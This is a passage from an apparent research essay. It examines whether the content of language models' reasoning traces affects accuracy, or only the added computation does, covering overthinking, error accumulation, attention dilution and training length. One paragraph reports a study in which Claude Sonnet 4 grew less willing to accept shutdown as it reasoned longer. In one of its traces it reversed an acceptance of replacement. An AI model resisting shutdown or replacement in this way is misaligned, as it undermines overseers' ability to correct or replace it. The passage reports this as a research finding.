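The third task provides the best evidence for premise 3. Models had to learn to sort ten vehicles into two categories, with feedback after every guess and up to 15 passes through the list. One feature predicted the category for eight of the ten vehicles, and each vehicle also had a unique licence plate. GPT-4o got all ten right by the second or third pass when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it still got only about eight right after 15 passes, the same score it would get by using only the one predictive feature.

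Liu and colleagues think that reasoning led the model to rely on the general rule and neglect the earlier feedback, which contained every correct answer. When they explicitly told the model to match licence plates, it did as well with step-by-step reasoning as without, so reasoning itself was not the obstacle.

A defender of the pure added-computation account could reply that the instruction changed the prompt as well as the trace, and that it would have guided silent computation too. The defender would still have to explain why extra computation made GPT-4o abandon a method that already worked. Hidden states could move towards the simple rule as positions are added, but there is no independent evidence that they do. Extreme length is also a poor explanation, because ordinary step-by-step answers already caused the problem.

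The parallel with people did not hold on the other three tasks. Reasoning often helped models detect logical contradictions, raising GPT-4o from 53.2 to 93.9 percent on one dataset, although Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly did worse with it. It made no significant difference when models judged how tilted glasses of water would behave, and it mostly helped when they chose the best of four apartments. Liu and colleagues explain that models know formal logic, lack the bodily experience that helps people with the glasses, and can look back at every detail of the apartments.

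In the original apartment study, the comparison group spent the time before choosing on an unrelated task. Liu and colleagues did not include a comparable condition in which models were given filler tokens in place of reasoning. Their results therefore show that step-by-step reasoning can lower accuracy, but cannot separate the effect of its words from the effect of the computation that comes with them.

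### Errors with a direction

If longer reasoning only made models more erratic, their wrong answers should be scattered. In the board game example, a random choice among the 18 wrong even numbers up to 38 would produce 26 about 6 percent of the time, but doubling the distractor's 13 also gives 26. One example proves little, and Gema and colleagues do not report how many wrong answers used a number from a distractor. The grade predictions are better evidence because they shifted towards the same features across hundreds of students. GPT-4o's long plateau at eight out of ten vehicles also matches a particular mistaken rule.

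These patterns count against purely random error as an explanation, but they do less to distinguish the content account from a biased silent process. A calculator with the wrong value stored for π makes systematic errors without using words. Similarly, hidden states could keep giving too much weight to a salient percentage or to the hours a student sleeps.

In each of these cases, the misleading information was available before the model began to reason. The 13, the sleep figures and the unreliable vehicle feature were in the prompt, and the model's associations with tired students came from its training. The direction of the errors therefore shows which information influenced the answer, but not whether it did so through the written reasoning.

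An error that depends on something new in the trace is more informative. In the zebra puzzle, the model rejected the right arrangement because it treated dancing and squash as conflicting, which no clue in the prompt implies. If it would otherwise have answered 8, the written mistake changed the result. A silent process could have made the same mistake, but it would also have had to carry out the long chain of deductions around it.

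### Why reading a trace does not reveal its causes

Suppose the hidden states already favour 26 before the model writes anything about 13 percent. Those states could then produce both the written calculation and the final answer. Deleting the calculation would not change the answer, yet the trace would look the same as if the calculation had caused it. A reader can see from the trace that certain words came before an error, but not whether the error would have happened without them.

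*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares how important reasoning steps look with how much they affect the model's chance of success. In its tests of Qwen3 models, turning on thinking raised the share of responses that already had a high chance of success at the first step from 24 to 61 percent. The paper describes the problems behind these responses as effectively solved before the response begins.

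That description may be too strong. A model can have a high chance of success at the start because it reliably writes the steps it needs, just as a careful person can be confident before starting a long sum that they will get it right. Still, the result means that later passages that look like breakthroughs often do little to change the model's chance of success.

The same paper finds that when a prompt contains a hint about the answer, most of the steps that follow have little influence. A distractor might likewise settle the answer before the model reasons, so that the reasoning only justifies it. However, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right on the counting questions when it did not reason, so the distractors alone did not settle its answers. Something during the reasoning changed them, whether the words or the additional computation.

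Readers also tend to look harder for mistakes when they know an answer is wrong. In the short, successful zebra trace, the model confused hobbies and sports much as in the failed attempt, but it recovered. An error in a trace is therefore not enough to explain a wrong answer. To estimate how much such errors matter, researchers would have to count them in correct traces as well, which they cannot do for OpenAI's models because the company does not show the full traces.

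The temptation to take a trace at face value is especially strong when it reads like introspection. Gema and colleagues also asked models whether they would mind being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted this fell from 60 to 47 percent, while o3's rose from 72 to 76 percent. In one long trace, Claude Sonnet 4 chose to accept being replaced, then wrote that deeper reflection revealed a subtle reluctance, and changed its answer. The passage reads like a report of what changed the model's mind, but it could equally be text that the model produced alongside the change. (The researchers found mostly flat or noisy results on their 14 other sets of questions about such attitudes.)

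Repeated attempts at the same question can provide firmer evidence. Every attempt starts with the same prompt and hidden states, and the attempts diverge only because the software picks tokens partly at random. If, just before answering, the model gives nearly all the probability to 2 in one attempt and to 26 in another, the tokens picked must have made the difference. That would contradict the claim that it doesn't matter which tokens a model produces. But different early choices can also change the length of a trace, so the effect might still come from the amount of computation and not from what the tokens mean.

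## The noise reply: errors accumulate whatever the tokens say

A defender of the pure computation account can explain a decline in accuracy without appealing to the meaning of the tokens. Every step carries some risk of a mistake, so a longer computation has more chances to fail. If that risk depends on the number of steps and not on their wording, the decline is not evidence about the tokens' content.

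In the simplest version, each step goes wrong with the same probability e, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the answer. The probability that all n steps go right is then

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, the formula gives 37 percent for 100 steps and less than 1 percent for 500. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to estimate how long a task a model can finish. A model that gets 99 percent of steps right has an even chance of finishing about 69 steps, while one that gets 99.9 percent right has the same chance of finishing about 693. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, made similar assumptions in a 2023 debate.

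The formula is clearly flawed as an explanation of overthinking because reasoning models can notice and correct errors. Sinha and colleagues assume no correction only to simplify the calculation. The formula also assumes that the task needs all n steps, but a model that overthinks has often already finished the necessary ones. An error in an optional recheck does no harm unless the model adopts the result. Finally, the formula predicts that accuracy can only fall as reasoning gets longer, but when models were forced to reason longer, accuracy rose before it fell.

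### Losing and regaining the right answer

A better model allows for repairs. Suppose that at every step a model holding the right answer loses it with probability a, and a model holding a wrong answer repairs it with probability b. If p(t) is accuracy after t steps, then

p(t + 1) = (1 − a) × p(t) + b × (1 − p(t))

Accuracy stops changing at b/(a + b), where losses and repairs balance. Each step multiplies the remaining distance from that limit by 1 − a − b.

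As an illustration with invented numbers, let a = 0.02 and b = 0.05. The limit is then 0.05/0.07, or about 71 percent, wherever accuracy starts:

| Task | Start (%) | After 10 steps (%) | After 30 steps (%) | Limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98 | 84 | 74 | 71 |
| Hard | 40 | 56 | 68 | 71 |

As in the earlier example of repeated rechecks, the same process lowers accuracy on the easy task and raises it on the hard one. (Real tasks would also differ in a and b, since a model probably loses right answers less often on easy questions.)

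With these rates, accuracy moves steadily towards its limit, but an average over many questions can still rise and then fall. Suppose half the questions are easy, with accuracy starting at 98 percent, a = 0.005 and b = 0.01. The other half are hard, with accuracy starting at 40 percent, a = 0.1 and b = 0.2. Both halves tend towards 67 percent, but the hard half gets there much faster. Average accuracy climbs from 69 to about 80 percent in ten steps, then falls back towards 67 as accuracy on the easy questions slowly declines. So the rise and fall in the experiments does not by itself require an explanation based on meaning.

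Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same equation and tested it. For five rounds, they gave each of eight models its own last answer and asked the question again. With a and b measured in a single round, the equation closely predicted accuracy in all five. For Llama3-8B, they also chose the first answers so that starting accuracy ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Accuracy converged to the same level from every starting point. Repeated rechecking can therefore lower a real model's accuracy, at least when it starts above that level.

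But each round showed the model only its latest answer, while a reasoning model can look back at everything in its trace. The tests also used older models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B. Yang and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover long chains of thought, and nobody has shown that a and b stay constant over thousands of reasoning tokens.

### A model of growing randomness

Ghosal and colleagues offer a different model to explain why accuracy rose and then fell when they inserted "Wait". In their model, longer reasoning makes a model's answers more variable without making its reasoning any better. They represent an answer as a point on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with mean m and variance s², and the reward for an answer follows another bell curve, centred on r with variance w². In these symbols, the expected reward is

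E = 1/√(2π(s² + w²)) × exp(−(r − m)² / (2(s² + w²)))

If the model's answers are usually far from r, some extra variance helps because it brings more of them close to r. Too much variance spreads the answers so widely that few are close to r.

The peak takes a few lines to derive. Write v for s² + w² and d for the distance r − m. Then

log E = −½ log(2πv) − d²/(2v)

The slope of this expression with respect to v is −1/(2v) + d²/(2v²), which is zero when v = d². Expected reward therefore peaks when

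s² = (r − m)² − w²

For example, when d = 3 and w = 1, expected reward is 0.010 at s = 0.5, peaks at 0.081 when s is about 2.8, and falls to 0.038 at s = 10. If the model's average answer is already within w of the best one, any extra randomness lowers the expected reward in this formula.

That last case is hard to explain by randomness, because the smallest model was already right on 82.2 percent of GSM8K problems before the first "Wait", so on most questions its typical answer didn't depend on randomness to be right. To raise accuracy to 87.3 percent, randomness would have had to correct more than a quarter of the wrong answers, even if it spoiled no right ones. Random changes to a numerical answer would hardly ever do this. Real corrections explain the early gains more easily, though Ghosal and colleagues call those gains largely an illusion.

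The line also represents mathematics problems poorly. If the answer is 70, then 69 earns no more credit than 10, so a wider spread of answers does not bring partial success. The model also assumes that longer reasoning changes only the spread of answers, not their centre. A distractor that pulled answers towards 26 would move the centre, so the model cannot represent that effect.

As evidence for growing randomness, Ghosal and colleagues measured entropy, which is zero when a model always gives the same answer and increases as its probability spreads over more answers. They stopped the smallest model after each "Wait" and sampled several answers from the trace so far:

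| Test | Average reasoning tokens | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 385 | 0.23 |
| GSM8K | 6,136 | 2.79 |
| MATH-500 | 2,657 | 0.02 |
| MATH-500 | 4,983 | 0.12 |
| MATH-500 | 16,109 | 3.0 |

The other two models showed the same upward trend. However, the final figure is too high to describe the spread of different answers. The model still got 78.3 percent of MATH-500 right at that length, which leaves only 21.7 percent of the probability for wrong answers. An entropy of 3.0 would then require about 1,300 equally likely wrong answers per question, even in the most generous units. The measurement probably also counts different wordings of the same answer.

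Entropy measured this way also misses much of the variation that the noise reply is about, because all the answers in each sample follow the same trace. If one trace always leads to 70 and another always leads to −10, each has an entropy of zero, even though their answers differ. The inserted "Wait" might also make a model less sure of its answer, regardless of the trace's length. All the evidence comes from small models, a limitation that Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge.

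### Errors that lead to more errors

The survival formula and the two-state model both assume fixed error rates. Serval (2026) points out in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* that a constant error rate produces the same kind of declining survival curve as a rising one. Researchers therefore have to check each step separately to find out whether errors become more frequent.

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that allows this check. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure must come from carrying out the steps. The main tests used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning tokens.

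All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly. Within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, so a constant error rate cannot fully explain the decline.

Either the growing context or the errors in it could have caused this decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which points to an effect of length. But it dropped further as the share of errors increased. They use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to err more often when its context contains its own errors. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue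 a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

Larger models also showed the effect. DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 and the largest Qwen3 model were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but less accurate when it contained errors. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, even when the researchers supplied worked steps to match the altered answers. Deleting older turns reduced it.

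Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, by contrast, had about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to seek correct answers instead of likely continuations. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may lead the model to approach each turn more independently. The reasoning traces did not refer back to earlier answers.

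This result favors reasoning models, but it doesn't cover errors in the trace a model is currently writing, because the planted errors were in answers from earlier turns. A model that ignores a wrong total from turn 40 might still build on a wrong line it wrote moments ago. Telling thinking models to recheck their earlier totals barely helped, and the models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

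Other results from the same task suggest that noise need not build up quickly in long reasoning. When models received many words at once and could reason before answering, GPT-5 completed 2,176 additions with at least 80 percent accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432. By the survival formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error per 10,000 additions. Most reasoning steps are harder than adding two numbers, but a 2025 model could already carry out thousands of simple ones with few uncorrected errors.

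### Is a written error still noise?

A random slip does not need a meaningful cause. A model may occasionally write 418 for 408 because the software picks tokens partly at random, or because a hidden state is slightly off. The slip's effects are harder to separate from content, since later steps use the number the model wrote.

Serval followed this process in Qwen3-8B, again without reasoning tokens. The model kept a ledger with a counter that went up by one with each record. It made no counting errors in 20 runs on one computer, a total of 8,000 steps. In a follow-up, Serval added 10 to one written count and let the model continue. The model carried on from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected itself. When a reminder of the true count preceded each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. In the two-state model, b was effectively zero until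 the correct number appeared in the context.

This was one small model doing a trivial task, but the alteration changed only a number's value and left the task as long as before, and the wrong value determined every later count. Sinha and colleagues likewise varied how many past answers were wrong while keeping the number of turns fixed. In both cases, errors spread because of which tokens were in the context. Content also matters in the two-state experiments, where Yang and colleagues passed only the model's last answer from one round to the next. If the answer's text had made no difference, accuracy would have settled after one round, but some models were still approaching their limit after five.

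Even over thousands of tokens, errors can build up only to a limited extent without passing through the text. A chain of errors, each building on the last, can be no longer than the network's depth unless written tokens carry it back to the first layer. A long trace could still contain many slightly faulty hidden states, all of which might affect the answer. But filler tokens would add this kind of noise too, and in the experiments with dots, accuracy fell only slightly at very long lengths.

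A defender may reply that a written 418 is just a stored value, and that a faulty memory cell in an ordinary computer spreads errors in the same way. The comparison is fair, and the model need not understand the number as a human reader would. Spreading errors therefore do not prove the strongest version of the content account, but they contradict the claim that tokens contribute equally whatever text they form.

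### Scattered errors and shared errors

The noise reply also implies that separate attempts at a question should rarely agree on the same wrong answer, because random errors scatter. A majority vote would then recover the right answer. If the model is instead biased towards a particular mistake, many attempts will share it, and voting will not remove it.

Suppose long reasoning lowers accuracy on a question to 45 percent. If the wrong attempts divide evenly among eleven answers, each gets 5 percent, and a vote among 25 attempts is right more than 99 percent of the time. If the wrong attempts all give the distractor's answer, that answer gets 55 percent, and the vote is right only about 31 percent of the time. Adding more attempts then makes the vote less accurate.

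If accuracy still declines after voting across traces, that would count strongly against purely random error. If voting removes the decline, the result would be less informative, because the content of the traces can also cause scattered mistakes. One trace might misread a clue, another might copy a number wrongly and a third might abandon a good method. Voting would remove all of these errors even if the written words had caused them. An error shared across traces doesn't show that the words caused it either, since a biased silent process could produce the same error.

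The voting experiments reported so far are not quite this test. Ghosal and colleagues divided a budget of 16,000 tokens among several traces and took a vote, so the traces they combined were short. Testing whether overthinking scatters answers would require a vote among traces that are each 16,000 tokens long. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that voting among answers given without reasoning helped only marginally, even with as many tokens in total as step-by-step reasoning used. This suggests that separate attempts often shared their errors, but it is not evidence about errors in long traces.

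Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the inconsistency of models' errors more directly. They sampled at least 30 answers per question and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence, their term, is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake. The table applies one of their formulas, based on squared error, to an invented question with four options, where A is correct.

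| Answers over many attempts | Accuracy (%) | Share of error from variance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0 | 0 |
| A 60%, B 40% | 60 | 60 |
| A 60%, the rest split evenly among B, C and D | 60 | 73 |

In the middle row, every wrong answer is B, as if B were a distractor, yet most of the error still counts as variance because the model chooses B only some of the time. A high variance share therefore shows that a model is inconsistent, but not that its wrong answers are scattered or that their causes are unrelated to content.

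Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. When they ranked questions by average reasoning length, variance made up a larger share of the error on questions with longer traces. Because those questions were also harder, the researchers then split the answers to each GPQA question at the median length, and the longer half was still markedly more inconsistent. Noise therefore increases with natural length in these models, though length may not be the cause, since a model that is doing poorly on a question may write more and vary more. But the two halves were about equally accurate, so this added noise cannot explain a large decline in accuracy.

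Requested budgets gave almost the opposite result. Larger budgets raised accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced variance's share of the error in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If noise simply built up with every added token, that share should have grown. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets help models backtrack and correct mistakes, which in the two-state model means a higher b. They also argue that variance usually accumulates over a sequence of steps unless something corrects it.

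They then combined up to 32 answers from o4-mini by averaging the probabilities it gave to each option. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts, while bias stayed the same. This confirms that combining answers reduces inconsistent errors but not systematic ones. But they did not repeat the test on questions where longer reasoning had lowered accuracy, so the result does not show which kind of error overthinking produces.

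The distractor experiments come closest to providing that evidence. Claude Opus 4's grade predictions shifted towards the same features across hundreds of students, and averaging would not remove a shift in a common direction. Its errors on the counting questions are harder to classify, because average accuracy does not show how they are distributed. An accuracy of 88 percent could mean that every question fails on 12 percent of attempts, or that 12 percent of the questions fail every time. Voting would correct nearly all the errors in the first case and none in the second.

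## The dilution reply: a longer context weakens attention to the question

Even if a model made no mistakes, a long reasoning trace might lower accuracy through its length alone. Attention weights add up to one, so every token the model writes takes some weight away from the question and the useful steps. If this explains the decline, the decline does not refute the pure added-computation account, because accuracy falls with the trace's length regardless of its content.

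*Look on Demand* (2026) makes this argument about models that reason in words about images. An image contributes a fixed number of tokens, so its share of attention shrinks as the written reasoning grows.

### How tokens share attention

At each position, attention gives a score to every token it can draw on. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights. If s is the score of the evidence, meaning the token the model needs, and sⱼ is the score of each other token, the evidence receives the share

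a = eˢ / (eˢ + Σⱼ e^sⱼ)

Suppose the evidence has a score of 8, so that eˢ is about 2,981. A thousand neutral tokens with a score of 0 add 1 each to the sum, so the evidence receives 2,981/3,981 of the attention, or about 75 percent. Replacing the neutral tokens with five competing tokens that also score 8 reduces its share to one sixth, or about 17 percent. It would take nearly 15,000 neutral tokens to reduce it as much.

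The thousand neutral tokens cause dilution through their number alone. The five rivals cause competition by similarity, which depends on their content, because a token scores highly only if its hidden state resembles what is relevant at that point. If a model has calculated a total of 467, a later line giving the total as 477 could be a strong rival, but a row of dots probably would not be.

A model can also compensate for dilution by number with a fairly small increase in the evidence's score. If the number of neutral tokens doubles, the evidence keeps its share if its score rises by ln 2, or about 0.69. With a score of 12, it would keep 91 percent of the weight among 16,000 neutral tokens. Each layer also computes attention several times in parallel, in units called heads, so a low share in one head doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost the information.

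In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) measured these scores in the heads that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, uses to find information. The passage containing the answer scored 7 to 10 points above a repeated filler sentence, but only 2 to 3 points above passages on the same topic that lacked the answer. A token in these related passages received, on average, about 340 times as much weight as a filler token.

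### Whitespace and masked padding

The best-known evidence that length alone lowers accuracy comes from Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split each short problem into evidence and a question, then inserted up to 30,000 tokens between them. The problems came from GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). In a fourth task, the model had to add up three of 50 variables.

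Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the evidence and question word for word for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems when essays were added as padding, but its accuracy fell by 24.2 points. Because essays might distract a model, the researchers also tried whitespace. With 30,000 tokens of it, accuracy fell by 48 points for Llama on the sums and by 30 points for Mistral-7B, another small open model, on GSM8K. In one example, a model writes that x2 equals 100, then concludes that it cannot solve the problem because it does not have the value of x2.

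Commercial models mostly performed better. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 solved every sum at all lengths. On GSM8K with 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7.0 points and Gemini's rose by 6.2. The results for Claude are less reliable, because the paper prints identical figures for two different tasks.

Finally, Du and colleagues masked the padding in the two open models, so that no position could attend to it. The evidence stayed as far from the question as before.

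| Task | Llama, no padding (%) | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens (change in points) | Mistral, no padding (%) | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens (change in points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of variables | 97.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −34.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −15.1 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −11.8 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −7.9 |

Dilution by the number of tokens cannot explain these losses, because masked tokens add nothing to the sum in the attention formula and so do not reduce the evidence's weight. The distance between the evidence and the question is a more likely cause. It may lower the evidence's score, or it may be a distance that did not occur in the model's training.

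Another version of the whitespace test is better evidence for dilution. Du and colleagues put the whitespace first and the evidence right before the question, so the distance between the evidence and the question stayed the same. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral.

### Neutral text and rival statements

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Yinuo Liu (2026) tested whether neutral text does the same harm. Liu hid one statement, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", in up to 32,000 tokens of other text and asked for the code. The neutral text was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence.

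A longer context barely affected the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, which stayed between 96 and 100 percent from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Three other small models did equally well up to 4,000 tokens, but a fifth, OLMo-2-1B, fell to 91 percent at about 2,000.

When Liu masked the same text, Qwen's accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell by 46 points. If dilution depended on the number of competing tokens, accuracy should have risen, because masking removes thousands of them. The result also suggests that Du and colleagues' masked test measured the effect of the gap more than that of a long text.

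Competing statements reduced accuracy the most. When Liu filled the same space with sentences giving codes for various nouns, Qwen's accuracy dropped to between 11 and 21 percent. Most of the loss came from sentences that gave the river itself a different code. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models were right 97 to 100 percent of the time without such a sentence and 25 to 52 percent of the time with at least one.

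Attention may explain less of this drop than it seems to. If one sentence gives the river's code as 4821, another gives it as 7310, and nothing marks either as correct, even a perfect reader can only guess. Liu mentions no such mark when describing the task, and the 32,000-token contexts contained about 50 rival codes on average. Part of the loss therefore probably occurred because the question had no clear answer.

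Liu also measured the share of attention that the final position gave to the true statement. This share explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in how much probability the models lost on the right answer, while length explained at most 8 percent. In contexts without a rival code, the share explained only 2 to 10 percent. Liu did not intervene on attention, so the link may not be causal.

The most important limitation is that finding a code is much easier than reasoning, and whitespace did lower accuracy on MMLU. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1 percent there without padding and 57.5 percent with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, but only 36.0 percent with 4,096 tokens of whitespace. Padding without content can therefore greatly reduce accuracy on tasks other than retrieval. Dilution from the number of added tokens does not fully explain this drop, since the same number of neutral tokens lowered accuracy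 by less than 2 points. Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU at greater lengths, and the only model with more than 3 billion parameters was a 7-billion-parameter model in the masked MMLU test.

### Evidence from longer documents

Research on documents also supports competition by similarity. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) kept the number of passages and their total length nearly constant while replacing strongly competing passages with weakly competing ones. Models then found the answer more often.

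Gao and colleagues varied the share of related but unhelpful passages in contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. On one set of questions, 58 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's total drop in accuracy came from the first tenth of these passages. This fits the formula, in which a few strong rivals take most of the attention weight and adding more makes less difference.

But another of their experiments supports an effect of length. They shortened contexts from about 131,000 to 47,000 tokens by removing either related passages or random ones, and accuracy rose by nearly the same amount either way. Removing random passages left every related passage in place, so it should have helped very little if the related passages were taking nearly all the attention weight. The random passages may have drawn more attention than the repeated sentence did, but the result is hard to explain by similarity alone.

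Gao and colleagues also tried to make Llama's attention more selective by adjusting the softmax function. If weak attention to the evidence caused the errors, this should have helped, but accuracy fell. The test is not decisive, because Llama had not learned to work with the altered function.

### From padded prompts to written traces

Du and colleagues suggest that their findings may help explain why long reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy. But in their main test, the padding came before the question, so the model could not use those positions to work on the question the way it can use reasoning tokens. A model that reasons can also restate the question or an important result, which puts a copy close to the answer.

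The losses also differ in size. On GSM8K, 30,000 tokens of whitespace lowered Llama's accuracy by about 7 points. When Ghosal and colleagues forced their smallest model to continue, its accuracy fell 17 points from its peak by about 16,000 tokens. The comparison is rough because that model was much smaller than Llama, but it gives no reason to think length alone accounts for the whole decline.

Lei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay*, studied attention in reasoning traces that models had written themselves. They identified the key steps in solutions to AIME problems, then inserted neutral line breaks between those steps and the answer. Increasing the distance by 40 percent lowered the key steps' attention scores by 19.2 percent in Qwen3-8B and by 3.3 percent in Gemma-4-31B. These are scores before softmax, so the drop did not come from the added tokens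 taking a share of the attention weight. Distance seems to weaken attention in a way that the simple example omits, because it holds scores fixed.

To counter dilution, Lei and colleagues had models periodically summarise their main results and continue from there, with the earlier reasoning still in the context. Across 24 combinations of model and benchmark, three such rounds raised accuracy by 1.65 points on average. Telling the models to keep thinking, without the summaries, raised it by 0.61 points. Both methods lengthened the traces. The summaries also gave the models a chance to correct earlier claims, so better attention may not be the reason they helped.

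Another of their experiments compares a real trace with junk of the same length. Qwen3-8B received one or the other, followed by a list of key results taken from the real trace, and then had to answer at once:

| Text before the answer | Tokens | Average probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Key results alone | 236 | 0.387 |
| Random strings, then key results | 16,967 | 0.127 |
| Full trace, then key results | 16,967 | 0.545 |

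The junk lowered the probability even though the key results came right before the answer, which suggests that the number of added tokens diluted attention. But each random string contained a number of up to four digits, and AIME answers are whole numbers, so some of the junk may have competed with the answer. The real trace was just as long and raised the probability, so the benefit of its contents outweighed any harm from its length.

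In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) asked models to solve several unrelated mathematics problems in one response and scored only the last. The models wrote most of the extra text themselves. All five open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, were less accurate on the last problem when other problems came before it, while commercial models lost less accuracy. In the models whose attention the researchers examined, the middle and late layers gave 10 to 16.5 percent of their attention to the earlier problems.

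Those figures show where attention went, but not that the shift in attention caused the errors. The earlier solutions were also mathematical reasoning, so they could have drawn attention from the question because of their similarity to it as well as their number of tokens. Some responses also reached the token limit, and Golikov and colleagues counted these as failures.

Deleting parts of a trace tests this more directly. If surplus tokens do harm by their number, removing any of them should help, whatever they contain. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Think Clearly*, repeatedly removed tokens from the stored context of a 7-billion-parameter model as it reasoned. Random removal left accuracy on AIME 2024 unchanged at 36.7 percent and raised it on AIME 2025 from 23.3 to 33.3 percent. Removing tokens from the steps that contributed least to a summary raised the two scores to 46.7 and 36.7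 percent. This is only slight evidence that content matters, because each test has 30 problems and the two methods differ by three problems on AIME 2024 and one on AIME 2025.

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) found that in models that reason about images, attention to the image fell as the written reasoning grew longer. But the researchers lengthened the reasoning by altering the model's hidden states, which may itself have shifted attention away from the image.

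### Less attention to the question, better answers

Filler tokens are a difficult case for the dilution reply because they take attention away from the question yet can improve answers. Brauer and colleagues measured the share of DeepSeek V3's attention that goes to the question at the position that produces the answer. Without filler, this share peaked at 15.8 percent, in layer 40. With filler, it fell to 3 or 4 percent in the same layer, while the filler received 13 percent with 10 tokens and 18 percent with 100.

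The answer position lost about three quarters of its direct attention to the question, but it could still get information about the question through the filler positions. A low direct share therefore does not show that a model has lost access to the question. Liu's measure would miss information that travels through the filler, because it counts only attention from the final position to the evidence.

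However, the filler experiments used hundreds of dots or counting tokens, while declines under forced lengthening appear after thousands of tokens. At those lengths, dilution from the sheer number of tokens might outweigh the benefit of extra positions. This might also explain why filler helped less when Brauer and colleagues used very long sequences.

### Which form would save the pure computation account

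If every token that is not evidence takes up about the same amount of attention, a decline in accuracy depends on how many tokens the model has written, not on their content. Such dilution by number would be compatible with the pure added-computation account. The tests with whitespace and shortened documents don't rule it out, especially in small models with very long contexts. But neutral text did almost no harm in Liu's retrieval test, and nobody has shown that dilution by number causes the declines seen in written reasoning.

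If similar tokens compete for attention, then the content of the trace matters. Suppose a model stops using the correct number, 467, because it has also written 477, which draws attention away from 467. A trace of the same length without 477 would not have done this harm, so how much the tokens contribute depends on the text they form.

A defender could reply that a wrong value encoded at a row of dots could compete in the same way. That is possible, but Liu produced large losses by changing the text without changing its length. Defenders who rely on this kind of competition therefore have to accept that it matters which tokens a model writes. As with the spread of written errors, they don't have to accept that the tokens' meaning to a human reader matters.

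## The training reply: models are run at lengths they were not trained for

Masked padding may have lowered accuracy because it separated the evidence from the question by a distance that was rare in training. A defender of the pure computation account can explain declines in long reasoning the same way. Training teaches a model to use a certain range of computation. Beyond that range, training has not corrected the model's mistakes, so accuracy may fall regardless of the tokens' content.

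This reply narrows the claim of monotone gain. If a(n) is again a trained model's accuracy with n tokens, and N is the longest run that its training prepared it for, the defender now claims only that

a(n + 1) ≥ a(n) for n < N

The reply also implies that training the model at longer or more varied lengths should delay or eliminate the decline, even if the content of the reasoning steps stays the same.

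### What makes a long run unfamiliar

A reasoning model learns to produce its stop signal once it has settled on an answer. When Ghosal and colleagues block that signal and insert "Wait", the model has to continue from a point where reasoning normally ended in training. Text supplied from outside can also be unfamiliar to the model. Wang and Reid ran 335 wordy rewrites of reasoning traces through a procedure that tends to reject tokens the model would be unlikely to write. It rejected the first token of every rewrite, even when the same network had written it under a different prompt. One token is weak evidence about a whole trace, but the result shows how easily supplied text can differ from what a model would write itself.

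A reasoning trace can also run past the token positions seen in training, though this is probably rare in the experiments on overthinking. Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *e3* that developers often train models on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, then limit answers to a shorter length in later training (32,000 tokens for Qwen3). A trace of 40,000 tokens would then use familiar positions, but the model would have had little training in reasoning at those positions. Ghosal and colleagues' models had a limit of 32,000 tokens, and their accuracy fell at lengths well below it.

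Training adjusts a looped transformer only for hidden states that arise within the trained number of passes, so when it runs for more passes, the hidden states themselves differ from those it was trained on.

### Loops that keep their answers

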